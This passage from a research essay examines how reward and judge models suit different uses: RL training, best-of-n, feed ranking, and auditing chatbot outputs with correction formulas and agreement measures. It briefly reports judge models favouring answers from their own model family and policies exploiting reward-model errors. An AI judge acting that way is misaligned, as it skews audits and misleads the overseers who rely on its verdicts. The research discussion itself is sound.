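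High variance wasn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the reference score did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

### Which errors do harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used the same formula for the push on each answer to sort errors by their effect on a training run. Giving a high score to a bad answer is harmful, as expected. But an error is usually benign if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, like answer C above, or if the policy almost never produces that answer.

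Some errors in a reward model can speed up training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a true value of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. The policy starts by giving the mediocre answer 50% of the time and the best answer 5% of the time, so its average value is 0. Training pushes the policy towards or away from each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its value and the average. With the true values, the push is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best one, so the policy settles on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.9, the push towards the best answer rises to 0.095, and the push for the mediocre one becomes negative. The policy then moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and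 colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Something similar happened when a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When each instruction earned half a point, the model could end up learning only the easier one. When only complete success was rewarded, it could learn both, but in about half the runs it learned neither because it so rarely succeeded by chance.

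Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the worse answer outscores the better one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it only if the worse answer also scores at least as high as the policy's average. Model 2 above would have a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, since its one mistake involves two answers below the average.

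They then trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and measured the gain in reference score. The table compares the gains from choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy and from choosing the one with the highest harm-aware accuracy.

| Policy | Gain, choosing by accuracy | Gain, choosing by harm-aware accuracy | Largest gain with any of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
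| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.187 | 2.187 | 2.257 |

Harm-aware accuracy picked out the best reward model for both Llama policies, made no difference for Qwen, and did slightly worse than ordinary accuracy for OLMo. Across all 13 reward models, its correlation with the gains was usually higher than that of ordinary accuracy, but it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead of on the training prompts, the correlations with the gains were negative.

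A reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show how much its results can vary between the policies it is used to train. In this experiment, a small InternLM2 reward model had an accuracy of 82.8%, the sixth highest of the 13. It produced the largest gain of all when used with OLMo. But the reference score fell by 1.945 when it was used with Llama-3.2-1B, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained model less than 1% of the time. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that worked well. Harm-aware accuracy is an improvement, but it would not have predicted this failure.

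### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. With a perfectly accurate reward model, it therefore always picks the answer with the highest true value, however small the gaps between the scores. Razin and colleagues proved that such a model is optimal for best-of-n. Their altered model was optimal for this use, even though it made reinforcement learning so slow. Whether the gaps matter therefore depends on how the reward model is used.

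Training and best-of-n selection also differ in which errors matter. According to Shang and colleagues' analysis, an error on an answer that turns up once in 1,000 draws has little effect on a short enough training run. In best-of-1,000, the same error can decide most of the results, as in the refund policy example. As a training run gets longer, the probability below which an answer's error is negligible shrinks exponentially.

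Malik and colleagues provide the largest comparison of the two uses. For best-of-n, they used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The correlation between the reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* and their best-of-n results was 0.87. A team that wants to do best-of-16 on similar questions can therefore learn a lot from these scores.

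For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model by PPO separately with 17 of the reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. Its average before this training was 54.1. Reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark tended to give poor results, but the gains from higher benchmark scores soon levelled off. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as a comparison model that had learned from the same preference data by a simpler method and averaged 60.3 on the tasks.

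Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse in PPO, and policies trained with them often failed to improve. Their developers had built these reward models from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix the problem. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than the PPO run used. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, which also predicted best-of-n performance well and reinforcement learning performance poorly.

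These results fit the theorem that different policies need different reward models, although the experiments don't test whether low variance was the cause. They also show why a single leaderboard is tempting, since it works well for one common use and a team can't tell from the score that it works less well for another.

### Judge models that reason before they answer

Developers often let a judge model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which usually makes the judge more accurate. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether it also makes the judge more useful for training other models. They worked on creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out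 pairs.

Two kinds of smaller judges, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the reference judge's verdicts. One kind reasoned before answering, and the other gave only its answer. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did on pairs of human-written stories.

The judges then trained policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for the same prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In five of the eight matched comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

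Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the more accurate 300-step version. For answer-only judges, size was a better indicator of how good the resulting policy would be. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

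The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results, because the answer-only judges were also trained differently, with supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The reference judge was an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have shared some preferences with the judges that did well. When a different judge model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line, and few readers would consider that good writing. The reversal holds when the reference judge does the scoring, but it is weak evidence about which kind of judge leads to better stories.

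### The objection that a perfect model would serve every use

Someone might accept all these results and still hold that accuracy matters most, because a perfectly accurate value model would serve nearly every use. Each gain in accuracy therefore seems to bring a model closer to being good for everything.

Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* that a good match with the target is not enough. The most detailed Dutch water model was too slow for the planners, and a value model could also be too slow for its purpose. Shang and colleagues trained each policy on nearly 10,000 prompts, with four answers per prompt and two passes, which required almost 80,000 scores. Even a perfect judge would need nearly eight weeks for one run if it took a minute per answer and scored them one at a time.

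A perfectly accurate reward model isn't always the best one for training a policy. Razin and colleagues trained one policy directly on the reference score, which by definition had no errors. For the first couple of passes, a less accurate reward model with higher variance raised the reference score faster. In longer runs, however, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. The case for accuracy is therefore strongest for long runs, where a model's errors have the most time to do damage. More accurate models also tended to reach a given reference score with less KL divergence, meaning the policy had moved less far from its starting point.

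Even if the objection is right that a perfect model would serve every use, a model with 82% accuracy may not serve a particular use better than one with 79%. Developers have to choose among imperfect models. When Malik and colleagues published their benchmark in 2025, the best reward model averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on questions with precise instructions. At that level of accuracy, it matters a great deal which questions a model gets wrong.

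Strong evidence, including theorems and experiments with both altered and ordinary public models, supports Malik and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. Their claim that accuracy is necessary fits their own 17 runs, in which low scorers did badly, but it needs qualification. RM-Gemma-2B, the inaccurate model with high variance, scores only 30.6% on *RewardBench 2*, not far above chance, yet in Shang and colleagues' experiments it produced the second-largest gain of the 13 models for two of the four policies. Its accuracy on pairs from the training prompts was 77.8%, the lowest of the 13 but far better than chance.

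A reward model seems to need reasonable accuracy on the pairs its use involves, and a general benchmark measures this only roughly. A team can still use benchmark accuracy to draw up a shortlist with little effort, particularly for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, the team would be wise to keep some lower-scoring models on the list, especially ones built from the same language model as the policy, and to choose from the list using short training runs.

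## What does a value model need in order to rank content?

A large platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so it chooses among them in stages. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram's main feed does this. A retrieval step gathers candidates from accounts the viewer follows and from elsewhere. An early ranking stage narrows them down, and a late stage scores a few hundred posts for each request. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, X also combines posts from followed accounts with posts it finds across the platform, and ranks them together.

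### How a value score enters a feed

Instagram's late stage gives each post a score of the form

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is a prediction, such as the probability that the viewer will like the post, and each w is a weight. Meta's engineers tune the weights through live experiments to improve a few overall metrics. They call the whole sum a "value model", although its terms predict behaviour and need not reflect what anyone values. On many platforms the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). A program that scores posts by human values would usually supply one more term, its score v multiplied by a weight of its own.

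Suppose post A has an engagement total of 0.8 and a value score of 2 out of 6, while post B has 0.5 and 5. If the value score has a weight of 0.05, A ranks higher, with 0.90 to B's 0.75. If the weight is 0.2, B ranks higher, with 1.5 to A's 1.2. Adding 10 points to every value score would raise both totals equally and leave the order unchanged, so the zero point of the scale doesn't matter.

The gaps between scores matter here. If the value model gave B a 3 instead of a 5, it would still put B above A, but B would need a weight above 0.3 to win, where 0.1 was enough before. Only the order of the scores matters when a value model sorts a feed alone, as in the experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. When its scores are combined with other signals, engineers can correct a uniformly compressed scale by raising the weight, but no single weight can correct a scale that is compressed in some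 places and stretched in others.

The other signals have scale problems too. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits, and the like term gets extra weight throughout a habitual liker's feed. A fixed weight on value may have less influence there than in other people's feeds.

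### Why the top of the order matters most

A hypothetical feed has ten candidate posts, which are numbered by true value from 1 (best) to 10, and shows three of them. Two value models each put 4 of the 45 pairs of posts in the wrong order, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 91%.

| | Order | Posts shown |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Model A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4 |
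| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Model A drops the best post to fifth place, where the reader never sees it. Model B lifts the worst post from tenth place to sixth, but sixth place is also out of view, so the reader sees exactly what a perfect model would have shown.

The discrepancy can be much larger in a pool of realistic size. The roughly 270 posts that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected for a feed make about 36,000 pairs, and 86% of those pairs include none of the twenty posts shown. A model could put the best twenty posts at the top, shuffle the other 250 at random, and have a pairwise accuracy of only 57%. Another model could put the best twenty in positions 21 to 40, keep everything else in order, and score 98.9% while showing none of the best posts.

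Real feeds have no sharp cut-off, because some people keep scrolling. A common solution is to give posts less weight the further down they appear. To measure how strongly a feed expresses a value, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues divided each post's score by log₂(position + 1), so the first post counts fully, the third counts half and the twentieth counts 23%. Model A still does worse than Model B by this kind of measure.

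Ranking involves only posts people have already written, so the reward model that overrated invented refund policies would do no harm in a help forum where nobody invents one. If somebody does, the model will rank that post first. In a pool of 270 posts, moving the worst one to the top misorders only 269 pairs, or 0.7% of the total.

### What happened when researchers reranked real feeds

Field experiments can test whether a modelled score has a useful effect in people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran one on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign to find out whether hostile political posts make Democrats and Republicans colder towards each other. They reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published a revised version in November 2025.

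Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans or support for partisan violence. A post with at least four yeses counted as hostile. Feeds stayed unaltered for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down in one group's feeds and inserted extra ones in another's. Each group had its own control group.

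Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced exposure to hostile posts. The treated participants saw 91% fewer of these posts than the controls, and afterwards rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, treated participants saw 23% more hostile posts and rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes.

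In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, randomly assigning 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five rankers for up to six months around the same election. On average, the rankers lowered an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. These effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

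How adequate each ranker is depends on the purpose. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and had no statistically significant effect on hostility. Another also demoted insults and moral outrage, and lowered the index by 0.042, although the difference between these two rankers was not significant. A third inserted news from 95 credible sources. It lowered the index by 0.044, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. That ranker looks adequate for reducing hostility but less so for giving people a feed they enjoy.

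Across all five rankers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform that ranks only by engagement therefore can't assume that people would spend less time on it if it changed its ranking.

### How accurate the scoring models were

Piccardi and colleagues checked their political classifier against 300 posts, each labelled by the majority vote of three people. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed posts and false alarms, was 91.3%. For the eight questions, they cite an earlier paper, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned a codebook for human annotators into prompts, and they report a high correlation with human judgement. They used GPT-3.5 because it balanced speed and accuracy well. The extension delayed a feed's first load by about three seconds, and the software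 recorded a "no" if an answer took longer than eight seconds. In their main text, Stray and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their rankers' scores.

Imprecise scores could be good enough for these experiments because the purpose was to change the whole set of posts a person saw over a week or more. Missing one hostile post, or demoting one harmless post, makes little difference to that set. But while sorting requires only that scores put posts in the correct order, a threshold such as four yeses also requires the scores to have a stable meaning. If GPT-3.5 had output yes too often, harmless posts would have crossed the threshold even if they all scored below the hostile ones.

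Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured accuracy more directly, on 4,562 posts each labelled by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on the 0-to-6 scale, while a single human annotator's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points.

Participants could still notice the ranking despite an error of almost a whole point. In one experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds made from their own posts, one in X's order and one sorted by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-sorted feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 90% for caring but only 47% for not upsetting other people, the lowest of the 19 values. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight and 61.5% if they had changed several.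 Both experiments were single sessions, and people may recognise a feed without benefiting from it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) came close to testing a ranker with no prediction error. They asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement-ranked tweets were more hostile towards the other party than the chronological ones (by 0.24 standard deviations). Users valued the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18), but rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06).

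The researchers then reranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers to whether they wanted to see such tweets. The reranked feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So even scores taken directly from users can fail if the purpose is to reduce hostility in general. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke the ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other party, instead of at random, the feeds had much less of this hostility and no extra tilt towards the user's own side.

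### When authors adapt to the ranker

The people who wrote the posts in these experiments had no reason to change what they wrote, but they would have one if a whole platform adopted a new ranker. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, since journalists and politicians might write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people. Milli and colleagues point out that people may already have learned from engagement ranking to write the hostile posts it favours. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in an analysis of ranking code that Twitter published, also warns that people can use a public formula to game the ranking.

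When authors adapt to what a feed selects, one round of selection becomes many. Choosing 20 posts out of 270 makes each chosen post 13.5 times as likely to appear as it would be under a random pick. This is a KL divergence of log 13.5, or 2.6 nats, somewhat more than best-of-16 sampling produces. Suppose authors then study the winners and write 270 new posts of the same quality and variety as those 20, and the feed again shows the top 20. The divergence from the original posts doubles to 5.2 nats. After four rounds it is 10.4 nats, slightly more than best-of-60,000. Real authors imitate less perfectly and can't see the scores, so the process would be slower, but it requires no model training.

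In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated such a process with a ranker that never changes. They took 20 queries from each of six domains, including shopping, news and debate, with 5 to 10 documents for each query. In every round, one language model ranked the documents. The researchers labelled the top tenth as winners and fitted a statistical model to find the five features, out of 25, that best separated winners from the rest. The features included length, readability and the density of citations. A second language model, instructed to preserve factual claims, then rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Every five rounds, a third language model, from another developer, rated the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

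Documents that resembled the winners tended to be better, but less reliably after 20 rounds than at the start. The rank correlation between resemblance and quality fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, 0.018 for books and 0.107 for web search. In runs that rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation hardly changed in retail or debate, where it had fallen by 0.047 and 0.065 in the main runs. In news it fell by 0.036 even with random targets, about a third of the 0.104 in the main runs, so some of the decline in news came from rewriting alone.

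The documents hardly got worse on average, with quality staying nearly level in several domains and rising in retail, so this was not overoptimisation. Instead, a document's resemblance to winning documents became weaker evidence of its quality. The study measures resemblance using a five-feature profile rather than the ranker's own order, and its simulated authors received a clearer signal than real ones would. It is good evidence that adaptation can make a fixed ranker less useful, but weak evidence about how fast this would happen on a social media platform.

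### How often to recheck a ranking model

A value model used for ranking can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. Meta's engineers tune all their weights jointly, and Chen and colleagues note that each new term disturbs the balance among the others. A value score that decided many close cases in March might decide few by June because someone has added a stronger engagement signal. Retrieval also matters, because a ranker can't promote a post it never receives. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues couldn't show people more posts about achievement when X's feed had supplied none.

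Users' reactions also take time to appear. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes a Facebook experiment with a partly chronological feed. Time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a later experiment, it fell by an average of 20% over three months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A ten-day trial like the one on X can therefore show that a ranker has an effect, but not that the effect will last. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a commentary in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker say that a finding about Twitter from four years ago may no longer apply to X.

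None of these experiments measured how quickly a value-based ranker goes out of date, so there is no well-supported fixed interval for rechecking one. A platform could reasonably recheck its ranker whenever engineers change the value model, its prompt, the retrieval step or the weights, and again about three months after each major change. It would also need a small continuous check, because authors can adapt at any time.

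That check has to use new posts, because a test set from before the launch contains no posts written in response to the ranker. It should also include posts from lower down the order. Reviewers who look only at the top three posts would not discover that Model A had ranked the best one below them. Comparing the posts shown with those left out is better than tracking the average quality of all posts, which stayed almost level in the simulation by Gao, Su and colleagues while the signs of a winning document became less informative. People can rate a random sample from each group without being told which is which. If the posts shown no longer get clearly higher ratings, the ranker is no longer adequate for choosing what people see.

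## What does a value model need in order to audit outputs?

An audit produces a finding, such as "2% of these answers break the rules", and that finding can be false if the model's scores are too high everywhere. A ranking model, by contrast, can score every post two points too high and still put the best posts first.

A value model can be good enough for one kind of audit and useless for another. Some auditors want to find individual faulty outputs so that a person can deal with them, as researchers do when they use Petri to choose which transcripts to read. Others want to know how common a fault is or which of two systems has more of it, as when SpecEval reported adherence rates for 16 models.

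Suppose a chatbot produces a million answers, and 0.1% of them give dangerous medical advice. A value model flags 95% of these faulty answers (its catch rate) and 1% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate).

### Flagging single outputs

The million answers include 1,000 faulty ones, of which the model flags 950. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged answers are therefore faulty.

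Machine learning researchers call the catch rate "recall" and the faulty share of the flagged answers "precision". Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, warn that a low false-alarm rate can hide many false alarms when nearly all cases are good. They also warn against relying on accuracy when good cases are this common. The model in the example judges 99.0% of the answers correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 99.9% correctly.

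Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged answers. Reviewers would need about 180 hours to read them all at a minute each, but they would have to read about 950,000 randomly chosen answers to find as many faults. The model is therefore a great help to reviewers who have the time. It would be a poor way to block answers automatically, because it would block more than ten good answers for every faulty one.

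### Estimating how common a fault is

The value model flags 1.094% of the answers, almost eleven times the true fault rate. An auditor who reported that figure as the fault rate would be badly wrong. But the share flagged has a simple relation to the true rate:

share flagged = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

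In the example, this is (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%. The auditor gets the correct percentage even though the model is wrong about most of the answers it flags.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 outputs that people had also labelled, the 95% intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true rate, while those around the corrected estimate contained it about 95% of the time.

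The correction requires someone to know the error rates, and for rare faults they have to know them very precisely. If people have checked m good answers to measure the false-alarm rate f, and c is the catch rate, the standard error of the corrected estimate is at least roughly

√(f(1 − f)/m) / (c − f)

With 1,000 checked answers, this is 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the fault rate the auditor is trying to measure. A margin of ±0.05 points would take more than 170,000 checked answers. People could get the same margin without a value model by reading about 15,000 randomly chosen answers and counting the faults.

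The correction works better when faults are common and the judge is accurate. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when it gives a more precise estimate than spending the same human effort on direct labelling. If half the outputs are faulty, a judge that is right at least 85% of the time on both good and faulty outputs is accurate enough. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

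For rare faults, auditors can combine the two methods. If people read a random 1,000 of the 10,940 flagged answers, they will find about 87 faulty ones, which implies about 950 faults among all the flagged answers, give or take 190. Dividing by the catch rate puts the true rate between about 0.08% and 0.12%. This approach needs far fewer labels and doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate, but it still depends on the catch rate.

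### Comparing two systems

If the value model makes the same kinds of errors on both systems, comparing them is easier than estimating either fault rate. The formula for the share flagged then gives

difference in share flagged = (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × difference in true rate

If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are each the same for both systems, and the catch rate is the higher of the two, then the system with the larger share of flagged answers also has the larger share of faulty answers, apart from sampling error. An auditor can conclude this without knowing the value of either rate.

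Suppose the company releases a new version of its chatbot that is just as safe as the old one. Its answers are more detailed, and the value model wrongly flags more of the good ones as dangerous advice, so the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1.5% |
| Answers flagged, out of a million | 10,940 | 15,935 |
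| Faulty share of the flagged answers | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Estimate corrected with the old error rates | 0.10% | 0.63% |

Reviewers who use the flags to find faults have 5,000 more answers to read but still find the same 950 faults. The corrected estimate is about six times too high, so the company would conclude that the new version is six times as dangerous as the old one. The correction makes the comparison worse, because without it the new version appears to have 46% more faults. If the false-alarm rate had fallen to 0.9%, the corrected estimate would have been slightly below zero, and the auditor would at least have known that something was wrong.

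*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure with real models. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but a judge model, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

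The explanation is Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Since the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

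Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and making weaker claims when the values differ. A shared correction can be wrong even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

If a company retrains its value model between two audits, the reported fault rate can change even when the audited system hasn't. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are faulty. One value model flags 100 of the faulty answers and no good ones, so it flags 10% of all answers. Another flags all 200 faulty answers and 100 good ones, so it flags 30%. Both models are 90% accurate, but switching from the first to the second would triple the reported fault rate.

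Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, argues that this kind of disagreement matters whenever people treat a model's output as a measurement. When developers train a model, the training data and the method determine what it measures, and several different models may pass the same accuracy test. Žliobaitė proposes an additional requirement called measurement stability. A measurement is stable if, for every two models m₁ and m₂ that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced,

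m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign ≈ allows for harmless differences of scale, such as the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

To show that accurate models can fail this requirement, Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical air-quality sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar average errors, gave similarly reliable uncertainty ranges, and were about equally robust to added noise. But the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature, so a scientist who replaced one model with the other could find a trend caused by the switch.

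This demonstration uses one dataset and two deliberately different sets of sensors, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The definition also leaves open how close "≈" has to be. But auditors can apply it in practice by training the value model several times, or using several judges, and seeing whether the finding changes. Testing a single model can't establish stability. Žliobaitė accepts that unstable models may still be very good for prediction, ranking or decision support.

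Stable measurements can also be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models and three people rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.16 to 0.33. This may be partly because an average of three people who disagree so much is unreliable. The models ranked the experimental settings in the same order, though their absolute scores differed, so they would be safer for comparing settings than for reporting how good the reasoning was.

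### How well judge models agree with people

Results are better when the criteria are concrete. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people each checked 30 responses for a particular rule violation. The judge model agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

Percentages like these can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each flag 1% of answers at random will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

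kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa is 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 among people, so the good result holds after correcting for chance agreement. The value model in the medical example has a kappa of only about 0.16, despite its 99.0% accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judge models and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the judges' raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa. A judge's rank also changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

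Kappa and precision both depend on how common the fault is. Youden's J doesn't, which is one reason *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing judges. The medical value model has an excellent J of 0.94 but low precision. J matters more for estimating a fault rate, while precision matters more to reviewers who have to read what the model flags.

Agreement between judges and people can also depend on what kind of prompt the audited system received. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether language models follow research integrity norms when users ask for help in different ways. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement was lowest when the request's purpose was hidden, both between judges and people and among the people themselves. If an audit used different mixes of framings for two systems, a change in the judge's errors could look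 like a difference between the systems.

### Bias towards a judge's own outputs, and sensitivity to presentation

Companies often audit a model with a judge from the same family. Suppose a judge audits one model from its own family and one from another company, 10% of each model's answers are faulty, and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% on both. If it catches 95% of the faults in the other company's model but only 85% in the model from its own family, it will flag 10.4% and 9.4% of their answers respectively. The model from its own family will look safer, although both are equally faulty.

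Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers when they really are better, or prefer its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when grading as when answering. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. The test compares the judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Without this baseline, a judge's incompetence can be mistaken for bias.

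A judge that didn't write any of the answers may still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges preferred models from their own family, even after adjusting for quality, and models that merely behave like the judge. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that attribute an answer to the judge itself or to another model can also bias verdicts in either direction. Auditors can remove these labels, but removing an answer's style is harder. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies style as one possible source of self-preference.

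A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdict when given the same comparison again, but often changed it when the two answers were swapped. An auditor who only checked repeatability would have missed this sensitivity to order. The bias towards long answers, which earlier studies had stressed, was very small in all 21 judges tested.

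Another problem for audits that put survey questions to a language model is that the answers can depend on the wording. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that Google's PaLM model gave different answers in 2022 when asked how important, how unimportant, or how "unimportant or important" religion was in its life. PaLM is an old model, and it was the system being audited, not the judge, but Johnson's remedy of averaging over several wordings would be sensible for judge prompts too.

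### A large audit of expressed values

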